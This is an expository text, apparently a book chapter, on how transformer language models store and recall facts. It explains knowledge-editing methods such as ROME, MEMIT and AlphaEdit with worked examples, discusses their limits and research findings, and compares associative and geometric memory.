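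*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) introduced the reading of an MLP block as a table of associations, in which each middle unit's pattern is a key and the vector it adds is a value. Meng and colleagues modified this slightly by treating the activity of all the middle units together as one key *k*, and the block's second weight matrix, W₂ in the formula given earlier, as a memory that turns keys into values. Recall is then a single multiplication, W · *k* = *v*, where W is W₂. Merkel's key is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and no unit has to respond only to her.

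Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), writes one new key-value pair into this matrix. Suppose an engineer wants the model to answer "French" for Merkel. ROME first computes her key *k*\* by running her name through the model after various snippets of random text and averaging the results. It then searches for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "French" when the MLP block outputs that value at the end of her name. A penalty discourages values that change how the model completes "Angela Merkel is a", so that she remains recognisably the same person.

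The remaining step is to change the weights by some amount Δ so that the new key gives the new value:

(W + Δ) · *k*\* = *v*\*

Many choices of Δ satisfy this constraint, and ROME picks the one that disturbs the existing memories least. If the layer already stores values for the keys *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on, the edit changes the output for each by Δ · *k*ᵢ. ROME minimises the sum of the squared lengths of these changes.

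Each row of Δ controls one number in the output, so we can solve for one row δ at a time. It has to produce a required change *d*, which means δ · *k*\* = *d*. Its total disturbance to the old keys is δᵀCδ, where C is the sum of *k*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ over all of them and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Minimising this under the constraint (with a Lagrange multiplier) makes Cδ proportional to *k*\*, so δ must point along C⁻¹*k*\*. Scaling each row to give the right *d* and putting the rows back together yields the update:

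Δ = (*v*\* − W*k*\*) · (C⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / (*k*\*ᵀC⁻¹*k*\*)

This is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, or a rank-one matrix. The matrix C is proportional to the covariance of the keys, computed without subtracting their mean. Nobody has a list of the keys a model stored in training, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from the keys that occur when the model processes Wikipedia text.

The formula also gives the side effects. For any other key *k*, the output changes by the change made for Merkel multiplied by

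(*k*\*ᵀC⁻¹*k*) / (*k*\*ᵀC⁻¹*k*\*)

A factor of 0 means the edit doesn't move that key, and a factor of 1 means it moves that key as much as it moves Merkel's.

### An example with two people

Suppose each key has only two numbers. Merkel's key is (1, 0), and the key for Helmut Kohl, an earlier German chancellor, is (0.6, 0.8). The value is a single number, and the model answers "German" if it is positive and "French" if it is negative. If the weights are (5, 5), Merkel's value is 5 and Kohl's is 0.6 · 5 + 0.8 · 5 = 7, so the model answers "German" for both.

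The engineer wants to move Merkel's value to −5, a change of −10. If C is the identity matrix, meaning that the old keys are spread evenly in all directions, the factor for Kohl is just the product of the two keys:

1 · 0.6 + 0 · 0.8 = 0.6

The update changes the weights to (−5, 5). Merkel's value is now −5, as intended, but Kohl's has moved by 0.6 · (−10) = −6 and is now 1. The model still answers "German" for him, but only by a small margin. If the engineer had pushed Merkel's value to −7 to be safe, Kohl's would have fallen to −0.2 and the model would have answered "French" for him too.

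The covariance helps preserve Kohl's value if keys like his are common. Suppose the sample contains his key nine more times, so that C becomes the identity plus nine times the matrix *kk*ᵀ for Kohl's key. The factor falls from 0.6 to about 0.09. The weights become roughly (−5, 11.4), which still gives −5 for Merkel and leaves Kohl at 6.1. But the value for a rare key at (0, 1) rises from 5 to 11.4. ROME reduces the change to Kohl's value by shifting the disturbance to a direction that is rare in the sample, which alters the values of people whose keys lie in that direction.

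Real layers have much more room, and single ROME edits did well in the original tests. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false claims to teach a model. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4 percent of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the true answer remained more probable 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary further training of a single layer reduced this to 40.4 percent.

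The edit sometimes affected more than the target sentence. After the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he invented the first vaccine and worked with the physician Joseph Lister. It placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Inventing a vaccine is plausible for someone in medicine, so the model evidently built new details around the edited fact. Meng and colleagues warn that such details have no basis in evidence. They also found that edits work in one direction only, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

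### Thousands of edits with MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to many facts at once with a method called MEMIT. If K₁ contains the keys of all the facts to edit and R the changes wanted for them, the update for one layer is

Δ = R · K₁ᵀ · (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is the covariance of the old keys, multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect them. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, ROME insists on the new value exactly, while MEMIT looks for the best compromise between old and new values. In the example with two people, setting C₀ to the identity moves Merkel's value only from 5 to 0, and Kohl's from 7 to 4. MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers, from the third to the eighth in GPT-J, so that no single matrix has to change much.

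The difference is large when there are many edits. Sen Sharma's team edited 10,000 true facts into GPT-J, which could already answer questions about roughly a quarter of them. With MEMIT, the model answered 96.7 percent of the questions correctly, and 89.7 percent when the team rephrased them. Its accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed, from 27.0 to 26.6 percent. When the team used ROME to make the same edits one after another, the model's accuracy was only 21.0 percent on the edited facts and fell to 0.9 percent on unrelated ones.

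*AlphaEdit* (2024) protects old facts more strictly than a method that weighs them against new ones. It allows only changes Δ that don't alter the output for a chosen set of old keys K₀, so that Δ · K₀ = 0. The directions that satisfy this make up the null space of K₀. If Kohl's key is the only one to protect, the allowed direction is (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to it.

Projecting an ordinary edit onto this direction keeps only the part of the edit that points along it. Kohl's value then stays at exactly 7, but Merkel's reaches only −1.4 instead of −5, because part of her key points the same way as his. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes this loss of strength as a tradeoff of the projection. AlphaEdit can partly avoid the loss by searching for the best update within the allowed directions. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026)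 explains that the search favours updates that fit the new facts and penalises both large changes and interference with earlier edits. In the example, the weights (−5, 12.5) give −5 for Merkel and 7 for Kohl, though the value for the rare key at (0, 1) rises from 5 to 12.5.

### Longer runs of edits and less familiar questions

An engineer maintaining a real model would edit it over months, as facts change. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this by editing GPT-J one fact at a time, using 2,000 facts from CounterFact. ROME forgot almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT, but with both methods, answers about neighbouring subjects got steadily worse. MEMIT's success with 10,000 facts therefore depends partly on receiving them all at once.

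*BetaEdit* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit has this problem too. On Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's changes to old outputs grew with each round of editing and were often larger than MEMIT's. In principle this shouldn't happen, because if each update leaves the outputs for old keys unchanged, so does their sum. *BetaEdit* attributes the problem to a null space that is only approximate, and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) adds that editors estimate it from a finite sample of keys. The small error from one edit does little harm, but the errors add up over many edits.

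People also ask about facts in ways that the original tests did not cover. CounterFact's rephrased prompts keep the subject's exact name, which keeps the key similar. The test also counts an edit as successful if the model rates the new answer as more likely than the old one, so an edited model can pass and still give a third answer. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) report in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* that edits to left-to-right models work for near-copies of the original prompt but not reliably for paraphrases or reversed questions. On a test that includes reversed questions, published editing methods for these models improved accuracy by less than three percentage points.

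ROME's 96.4 percent score on rephrased prompts is therefore a poor guide to how an edited model will behave in use. It also doesn't measure ripple effects, the changes in other beliefs that should follow from an edit.

### Edits that work in the wrong place

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit by causal tracing, and the success of the edits seemed to confirm that the model stored the facts in those layers. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J answers correctly, traced each one, and applied ROME at nine layers. If editing works best where the model stores a fact, edits should work better at layers where tracing finds a strong effect.

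They found no such relationship. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, success was slightly lower for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet editing within this range worked.

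One reason to be careful with these percentages is that tracing had little variation to explain. ROME's average success was above 96 percent of the possible maximum at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, a second model and a second dataset. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, tasks where knowing a fact's location ought to help. Across all these variants, tracing explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variation. The tests used short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently.

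Hase and colleagues' explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Every layer adds to the same vector, so a strong enough addition in one layer can override what several others have added. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact. Hase and colleagues still find this puzzling, because rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests it matters where information enters. Even so, a successful edit in a layer doesn't show that the old fact was stored there.

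### Several paths to "German"

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examined the enrichment stage more closely, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For every fact, the paper looked for the layers that must process the name before the model can answer. Such a set of layers is a path, and it is minimal if removing any layer loses the answer.

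They first found where the path ends, using an operation they call "lock". It copies the name's vector from one layer into all later layers, so the model can't process the name any further. In their illustration, locking Merkel's vector too early makes the model output something like "The" instead of "German". The path ends at the first layer where the model still outputs "German" after the vector is locked.

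A second operation, "isolate", shows which of the earlier layers the model needs. It sends the name's vector through only a chosen list of layers, each receiving the output of the previous one on the list. In the skipped layers, the researchers insert vectors from a run on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". If the model still answers "German" and not "English", it does not need the skipped layers. The search starts from the raw vector of the name and repeatedly makes the longest jump that preserves the answer. For Merkel, a jump straight to layer 5 produces "English", but a jump to layer 4 preserves "German", as does the next jump, from layer 4 to layer 8.

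Hochman and colleagues then repeated the search without requiring the path to end where the first one did. For about four facts in five, they found a second path that was longer and ended deeper in the model. The step counts in the table include the starting vector as one step.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| First path: average last layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
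| First path: average number of steps | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| First paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Second path: average last layer | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Second path: average number of steps | 9.47 | 10.47 |

The word "non-contiguous" in the title describes Qwen better than Llama, because two thirds of Llama's first paths use every layer up to the end. The evidence that recall takes several steps is strong for both models. For about a third of the facts, the researchers could join the beginning of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer.

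The vector at the end of the path is not always enough either. When the researchers gave it to all the later layers but replaced everything before it with vectors for the other person, Llama failed on 44.5 percent of the facts and Qwen on 56 percent. In those cases, later words in the prompt must also take information about the name from earlier layers on the path. So there may be no single point at which the model has finished retrieving the fact.

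Hochman and colleagues suggest that this explains the mismatch between where a fact is stored and where edits work. If a model needs several transformations to get from "Merkel" to "German", changing any one of them can change the answer, whether or not that layer stores the fact. This explanation fits the earlier results well, but it remains a hypothesis because the researchers did not edit any models. A second path also need not contain a second copy of the fact, since some of the later layers might, for example, derive "German" from Merkel's country.

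The researchers acknowledge that they could make the models use the deeper paths by intervening, but don't know whether the models use them in normal runs. These paths could be leftovers from training. Their depth also depends on the method. When the researchers stopped inserting vectors for another person, Llama's second paths ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93. The search tries only one jump at a time and may miss other paths, so there could be more redundancy than it found. If the models do use the deeper paths in normal runs, an edit that blocks only the first path might leave the old fact recoverable.

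### Whether a network has separate beliefs

In 1990, the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon asked whether networks like these can have separate beliefs. Their paper, *Connectionism, Eliminativism, and the Future of Folk Psychology*, starts from the way people ordinarily explain one another. We say that someone has forgotten one thing but remembers the rest, or that a woman went to her office to send an email and that her other reason for going played no part. Such explanations assume that each belief is a distinct state with its own content, and can cause behaviour separately from the person's other beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon call this propositional modularity.

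Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network, with four units in its middle layer, to judge 16 sentences such as "Dogs have fur" as true or false. They then trained another network on the same sentences plus one more. The two networks had quite different weights, and each weight helped with many sentences, so no part of either network stood for a single sentence. They argued that it therefore made no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one particular sentence had caused an output. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense. Editing experiments can test their claim about networks.

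ROME's results count against the claim in its simple form. Ramsey, Stich and Garon looked for beliefs in individual units and weights, but a network can also store facts separately as directions. If the old keys are evenly spread, editing one fact has no effect on another whose key is perpendicular to it, even if the edit changes every weight in the matrix. Similarly, in the six-unit Hopfield network, removing pattern B changes all 15 weights but leaves pattern A intact. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's network had little room for this because its four middle units allow at most four perpendicular directions for 16 sentences, while a layer in a large model has thousands.

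This separation is a matter of degree, though. Merkel and Kohl overlap by 0.6 in the example, and the damage from long runs of edits suggests that overlaps are common in real models too. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the old belief was a distinct state. Given the results of Hase and colleagues, ROME may be adding a new association that outweighs the old one. So it seems that one can often change a model's answer about one fact in isolation, but that this doesn't establish propositional modularity.

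*A Philosophy of Model Editing*, a 2026 conceptual essay (ICLR Blogposts), goes further with the slogan "A fact is not stored; it is enacted." On this view, the model's answer that Rome is the capital of Italy emerges from a path through the space of activations and is not retrieved. The words "it is enacted" reasonably describe what Hochman and colleagues found, since "German" becomes available only after several layers have processed the name.

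The first half does not follow, because the counting argument about random digits applies here too. If two models reliably give different mother tongues for the same invented person, their weights must differ, and that difference is stored information about her, however many steps it takes to turn it into an answer. It is therefore natural to describe the recall of facts that a model could not have guessed as lookup through shared weights.

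The essay is more convincing when it compares forgetting in a network to suppression. It argues that networks encode facts redundantly, so a single update rarely removes every route to the old answer. The second paths in Llama and Qwen give this some support, though the models may not normally use them.

### Models that don't read from left to right

Masked diffusion language models generate text by filling in hidden tokens, and each token can draw on the words after it as well as before it. Guo and colleagues studied two of them, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. In both, the first attention layer carries the wording of the relation into the name's position, and early MLP blocks then use this mixture to look up the fact. The key therefore represents something like "Merkel, asked about her mother tongue", and it changes when the question is reworded. A left-to-right model can form such a mixture only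 if the relation comes before the name, as it does in the Merkel prompt.

An edit based on one sentence therefore misses many other ways of asking for the same fact. Guo and colleagues' method averages the key over several partly hidden versions of the sentence and adds a separate edit for the reverse direction. This raised accuracy on reversed questions from 22.4 to 63.2 percent in LLaDA and from 20.3 to 83.6 percent in Dream. Natural questions with free-form answers were harder. Of the answers that were wrong before editing, only 32.5 percent in LLaDA and 44.6 percent in Dream became at least partly correct.

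## Facts stored as distances between learned vectors

Locate-then-edit methods treat the vector for a name as a key and look for the fact in the weights that turn this key into an answer. But training also sets the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. If training places the embeddings of related things near each other, their positions can carry facts, as positions on a map do. An editor who changes only the weights that process the embeddings may then miss part of what the model has stored.

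### Two ways to score a pair

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, distinguish two kinds of memory on this basis. They describe a set of facts as a graph, with a node for each thing and an edge between any two things that training presents together. A model has memorised the graph if, given a node *u*, it scores the neighbours of *u* highest as the next token. In an associative memory, the score for *v* is

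f(*u*, *v*) = Φ(*u*)ᵀ · W · Φ(*v*)

Here Φ(*u*) is the embedding of *u*, and W is the sum of the products Φ(*u*)Φ(*v*)ᵀ over all edges. The embeddings are arbitrary and nearly perpendicular to one another, so they contain no information about the graph. All the facts are in W, and the model looks them up there. W works like the key-value matrix that ROME edits.

In a geometric memory, there is no matrix between the two embeddings:

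f(*u*, *v*) = Φ(*u*) · Φ(*v*)

This dot product is large when two vectors point in similar directions, so training can give neighbours high scores only by arranging the embeddings themselves.

| | Associative memory | Geometric memory |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the facts | The matrix W | The embeddings |
| Recall of stored pairs | Precise | Approximate |
| Description length | Grows with the number of edges | Number of nodes times the length of each vector |
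| Pairs that never occurred together | No information | A rough distance |

Both columns describe ideal cases, and a real network can combine the two.

### Four stations on a line

Suppose a railway line has four stations, A, B, C and D, in that order, and the training text mentions two stations together only if they are neighbours. In an associative memory with embeddings (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, W has a 1 for A–B, B–C and C–D in both directions and a 0 everywhere else. The scores for A–C and A–D are both 0, so they don't show that C is nearer to A than D is. To work that out, the model would have to look up A's neighbour and then that station's neighbour.

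For a geometric memory, give each station a single number, its position on a line. Neighbours should be close together, so we look for the positions *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that minimise

(*a* − *b*)² + (*b* − *c*)² + (*c* − *d*)²

The positions must add up to zero and their squares must add up to one, since otherwise all four stations could sit on the same spot. The solution comes from the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each edge. Its rows here are (1, −1, 0, 0), (−1, 2, −1, 0), (0, −1, 2, −1) and (0, 0, −1, 1). An eigenvector is a list of numbers that a matrix only rescales. The Laplacian's first eigenvector gives every station the same number, which is useless. The second, which the matrix multiplies by 2 − √2 or about 0.586, gives the positions we want:

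(0.653, 0.271, −0.271, −0.653)

The stations come out in the right order, and we can also compare pairs that never occurred together:

| Pair | Steps apart | Lookup score | Dot product | Distance on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| B–C | 1 | 1 | −0.07 | 0.54 |
| C–D | 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| A–C | 2 | 0 | −0.18 | 0.92 |
| B–D | 2 | 0 | −0.18 | 0.92 |
| A–D | 3 | 0 | −0.43 | 1.31 |

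The table also shows that the geometric memory is less precise than lookup. B and C look further apart than A and B, although both pairs are one step apart. The three real edges still have the highest dot products, but B–C's is only 0.11 higher than A–C's, compared with a margin of 1 in lookup. A's dot product with itself (0.43) is also higher than with any other station, so the geometry alone would give "A" as the answer after "A". Noroozizadeh and colleagues report that networks usually learn an extra mechanism to prevent this.

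The geometric memory is not much shorter either, since it needs four numbers where the lookup table needs three edges. It reveals more because it drops the finer eigenvectors, which blurs the list of edges but keeps the graph's large-scale shape. A memory that kept every eigenvector, with suitable weights, could reproduce the list exactly, and its scores would then show no more than lookup does.

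### Finding the start of a path from its end

Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a path-star graph to test whether real networks build such maps. In this graph, thousands of separate paths of equal length lead out from one central node. Given the last node on a path, the model has to list the path's nodes in order from the centre outwards. The first node after the centre is the hard one to predict, because the model must choose among thousands of paths. Each later node follows from the one before.

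The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on every pair of neighbouring nodes in the graph. They also trained it on 75 percent of the paths, with each example giving a last node and its whole path, and tested it on the remaining 25 percent. No training example linked the last node of a test path to its first node, and the model could not write out intermediate steps.

On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, the model chose the right first node with as much as 100 percent accuracy. With 10,000 paths, a random guess would be right one time in 10,000. The model also succeeded when the researchers trained it on only the first node of each path, without any help from the later nodes. Mamba, a network design without attention, gave similar results.

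Training should not have been able to find a solution based on lookup. To get from the last node to the first, a model would have to look up the preceding node, then the one before that, for up to ten steps. A transformer can represent such a chain, but training improves a network by small changes that each reduce its error a little. A chain with nine correct steps and one wrong step gives an answer as wrong as a chain with none correct, so the error does not fall until every step is right. Noroozizadeh and colleagues estimate that the search takes time exponential in the length of the path, but acknowledge that nobody has proved this for their task, because most existing theorems cover only the worst-case functions in a class.

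Two experiments support the estimate. When the researchers froze the embeddings at random values, so that the model had to rely on lookup, the model failed to learn such compositions. Transformers also fail on an earlier version of the task by Bachmann and Nagarajan, which puts a new graph in each prompt. They pick a path at random, even when the graph is small.

A geometric memory reduces the chain to one step. If all the nodes on a path have similar embeddings, the model only has to find the neighbour of the centre whose embedding is closest to the last node's. The researchers found this arrangement in the trained models, where the embedding of a path's last node was closer to that of its own path's first node than to those of other paths' first nodes.

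For large graphs, training had to include each edge in both directions. Language models that learn "A is followed by B" often can't say what comes before B, a failure known as the reversal curse. The training data included reversed edges but no reversed paths. Models trained on small graphs learned a geometry even without reversed edges.

The model clearly regenerates the first node of a test path, because it learned the edges but no association between the path's two ends. Its success also shows that memorising facts one at a time can create structure that answers other questions. An engineer could therefore find that a model contains a fact no training text stated.

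### Why the map forms

Both kinds of memory fit the training data. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four possible reasons why training ends up with the geometric one, but could not explain it.

Training data, network size, ease of learning and compactness do not seem to explain why the model built a map rather than a lookup table. A map also formed when the researchers trained only on edges, without path-finding examples. The same small networks had room for a lookup table, since they learned the edges by lookup when the researchers froze their embeddings. On a tiny path-star graph, lookup took two training steps, while the geometry took about a hundred. For sparse graphs such as these, lookup needs at most twice as many bits as the map.

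The researchers got further with a simpler network that has only an embedding table and can't use ordinary lookup. On small graphs, it learned embeddings that matched the leading Laplacian eigenvectors, like the positions of the four stations. It did so even when each vector had 100 numbers, far more than the number of nodes in the graph, so a shortage of space doesn't explain the result. But studying this network can't explain why a transformer, which could use lookup, builds a map instead.

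The transformers' maps were also less tidy than the simpler network's. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that transformers mix geometry with some lookup, but say it is unclear how to separate the two in a network with many layers. They ruled out only straightforward versions of the four explanations, partly in tests on tiny graphs, so a subtler pressure on training could still explain the result.

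They also say that lookup is enough to explain how transformers recall unconnected facts. Merkel's birthday and the height of the Eiffel Tower, for example, don't constrain each other the way stations on a line do.

### Several attributes in one vector

A person's vector can still encode arbitrary facts about that person. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a subject's embedding combines all of the subject's attributes and the MLP block selects the one needed to answer the question.

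Suppose the first two numbers of Merkel's vector encode her mother tongue and the last two her birthplace, with (1, 0) for German and (0, 1) for Hamburg. Her vector is then (1, 0, 0, 1). A question about language adds a signal *g* = (1, 1, 0, 0). For each number *z* in the vector, the MLP block computes

max(0, *z* − 1 + *g*)

This returns *z* where *g* is 1 and 0 where *g* is 0. The output is (1, 0, 0, 0), which encodes German with the birthplace removed. The block contains no facts about Merkel, and the same formula works for anyone.

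Ravfogel and colleagues proved that for *R* relations and *N* subjects, a small MLP block and embeddings of a length proportional to *R* · log *N* are enough to store the facts. As in Basareh and colleagues' models, every subject needs its own vector, so the design uses about as many parameters in total as a lookup design, but it stores the facts in the embedding table instead of the MLP block.

To see whether training finds this solution, the researchers used 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, with attributes assigned at random so that the model could not predict them. A one-layer transformer learned every fact for 16 relations with 128 numbers per embedding. When the researchers froze the embeddings at random values, it needed 512 numbers per embedding. In the models with trained embeddings, a linear formula for each relation could recover the attributes from the subject's vector almost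 perfectly.

They then tested whether the MLP block itself held any of the facts. After training, they froze the model, invented new random facts and calculated embeddings to encode them. The frozen MLP block gave correct answers to many questions about the new facts, although it had never been trained on them. A block that stored the old facts as key-value pairs could not have done this.

The models' mistakes also fit the design. When the embeddings were too short to hold all the facts, 78 to 84 percent of errors gave the right subject's attribute for the wrong relation, such as answering "Hamburg" when asked for Merkel's mother tongue. If errors were random, 0.37 percent would be of this kind. At about the same accuracy, this kind made up 39 percent of errors in models with frozen embeddings, compared with 84 percent in models with learned embeddings.

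The model is still using lookup here, although Ravfogel and colleagues call this geometric. Training had to store each random attribute, and it did so in the subject's vector instead of the MLP block. A geometric memory can therefore regenerate an answer if it follows from other facts, and look it up otherwise.

The location of a fact matters for editing because, on this account, a rank-one edit to the MLP block would leave "German" in Merkel's vector and add an exception to a selector also used for everyone else. Changing her vector would be cleaner. When the researchers made the smallest change to a vector that should swap one attribute, the model usually gave the new attribute and kept its answers about the other relations, which is possible because random attributes can occupy separate directions in the vector. Editing research still tends to start from the key-value account, as *Editing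 Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) does.

### Moving one station

Moving a station changes all its relations at once, like moving the mountain on the map in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example. Suppose station A moves to the other end, so that the line runs B–C–D–A. In a lookup table, the engineer removes the entry for A–B and adds one for A–D. In the geometric memory, the engineer moves A from 0.653 to about −1.04, just beyond D. This produces the correct ripple effects, increasing A's distance to B from 0.38 to 1.31 and reducing its distance to D from 1.31 to 0.38.

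Changing a single answer can require moving several stations. Suppose an engineer wants to make A next to D without changing any other answer, including that A is next to B. The line then becomes a ring. No arrangement on a line can put all four neighbouring pairs equally close, so the other stations also have to move, into a second dimension. If the new answer contradicts the others, no map can represent them all, whereas a lookup table can store them all. Many tests of knowledge editing require this kind of change, since they insert one false fact and count any change in other answers as damage.

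### Edits that break a ring

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tested such edits on a transformer with a known map. They made three rings, each containing the same 2,048 invented entities in a different random order. Each ring had eight relations, one for each neighbour up to four places away in either direction. The training text consisted of random walks along these relations.

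A two-layer transformer learned the facts with 94 to 99 percent accuracy. It did about as well on relations that were withheld from training but followed from others, such as an entity's anticlockwise neighbour when training had given only the clockwise one. It was 79 to 94 percent accurate on new combinations of two relations. The model's internal vectors for the entities also formed rings in the right order, so it had learned more than a list of separate facts.

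The researchers then changed one fact at a time. Some edits corrected a mistake the model had made in training. Others replaced a correct answer with a false one, one to four places further along the ring. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on a ring that the edit did not target and the editing method was not configured to protect. PMET is another locate-then-edit method.

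| Method | Correction | False by 1 place | By 2 | By 3 | By 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −21.8 | −1.8 | −67.0 | −76.1 | −77.9 |
| MEMIT | −6.5 | −1.2 | −51.9 | −64.0 | −70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | −3.8 | −0.9 | −47.5 | −59.6 | −66.1 |
| PMET | −2.0 | −1.0 | −43.4 | −44.3 | −52.7 |

Inserting one false fact that was two places from the truth therefore destroyed about half or more of what the model knew about an unrelated ring. Even correcting a mistake made the model worse overall. Inserting an answer that was wrong by one place did little harm, probably because it was already close to the old answer on the map.

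Nishi and colleagues call the distortion of the map representation shattering. To measure it, they compared the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit:

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

Each D is a table of these distances, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For ROME, R on the untargeted ring was 1.84 for false answers one place away, 21.89 for two places and 28.68 for four. Among corrective edits, R accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in accuracy loss.

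The researchers conclude that edits do more damage the further they move an entity, and that the broken map causes the loss of accuracy, though they don't claim to have proved the causal link. The results for the newer methods fit this conclusion less well. With MEMIT, R on the untargeted ring was 7.49 for moves of two places and 7.70 for moves of four, while the accuracy loss grew from 51.9 to 70.3 points. A distant answer may also require a larger change to the weights, which could independently distort the map and spoil the answers.

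The model also had very little room, with only 24 numbers per vector to represent 2,048 entities in three orders. Large models have far more room, and single ROME edits to GPT-2 XL did little damage to neighbouring facts. So the experiment shows how an edit can break a map, but the amount of damage probably doesn't carry over to large models.

One way to protect the distances between learned vectors is to store edits separately. *EngramEdit* (2026) writes new facts into a separate memory that the model reads when it processes particular short sequences of words. Switching off the updates for one fact almost completely undid that edit, and the model on average preferred the original fact again, so the old belief was still in the rest of the network. Switching off an equal number of unrelated updates had no effect.

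### How far this carries over to language models

The evidence from symbolic graphs applies only partly to ordinary language. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say that they showed successful path-finding only on a symbolic task with a few graph shapes, in small and medium-sized models, and that extending it to language is far from simple. In their graphs, every node is one token with one embedding, whereas a language model has to combine the tokens of "Angela Merkel" into one vector before it can position her relative to other entities.

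Real models do contain vectors from which one can read several attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear formulas to read attributes from the vector at the end of each name in five language models. When tested in three models on Wikipedia facts that the models knew, the formulas ranked the correct answer first in the whole vocabulary 53 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always choosing the most common answer. The formulas worked best about three quarters of the way through the network.

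This result is only a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge, and lookup could also produce it. If the early MLP blocks that Geva and colleagues studied look up attributes as key-value pairs, the attributes would still be readable in later layers. The experiment with frozen MLP blocks could distinguish between these explanations, but the researchers ran it only on the one-layer model.

Other evidence suggests large models do not always build a map when they could. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 open models, with up to about 70 billion parameters, short prompts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". The larger models could work out that Alice is Carol's grandmother, even with made-up names. By mixing internal states recorded from different prompts, the researchers found that the models mainly stored the separate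 links and combined them when a question required it, instead of placing everyone in a shared coordinate system. But these relations were in the prompt, so the models held them in activations. The path-star results suggest that relations stored in the weights can behave quite differently.

Editing several facts about the same subject also causes problems in large models. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) reports that locate-then-edit methods can make a model recall all the new facts when prompted with the exact wording of the edits, but that the model fails badly when the same facts come up as questions or instructions. The paper's explanation is, roughly, that the new wording moves the model's internal vector too far from the edited one for the edit to work. This differs from shattering because the model fails to recall the edited facts themselves.

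The months of the year are the closest match to the ring experiments, because they form a visible ring in the internal vectors of several language models. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to give Llama 3 8B 36 false facts about months. For example, they changed the completion of "January is followed eight months later by the month of" from September to August, July or June. The further the new answers were from the correct month, the more the ring broke up and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning test. The ring also broke up in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters.

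These 36 edits all contradicted the same 12-month cycle, so they put much more strain on one map than an ordinary correction would. Nishi and colleagues found a much smaller effect with less concentrated edits. They used ROME to change which country GPT-2 XL assigned to each of 25 European cities, one city at a time. Moving a city to the country furthest away on the model's own map distorted the vectors only about 15 percent more, on average, than moving it to the nearest one.

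## Answers that were never stored: sums, two-step questions and implied beliefs

A map can be used to answer questions about two stations that no training text mentioned together, but only if both stations are on it. Addition isn't limited in this way, because a short table and one rule are enough to solve every addition problem, including those nobody has ever written down.

### One hundred sums and a carrying rule

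Children who learn to add on paper memorise the 100 sums of two digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and a rule for longer numbers. Starting from the right, they add the digits in each column, write down the last digit of the total and carry a 1 if the total is 10 or more. If the digits in column *i* are aᵢ and bᵢ, and cᵢ is the carry from the column to the right, the digit to write down and the next carry are

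sᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10

cᵢ₊₁ = 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise

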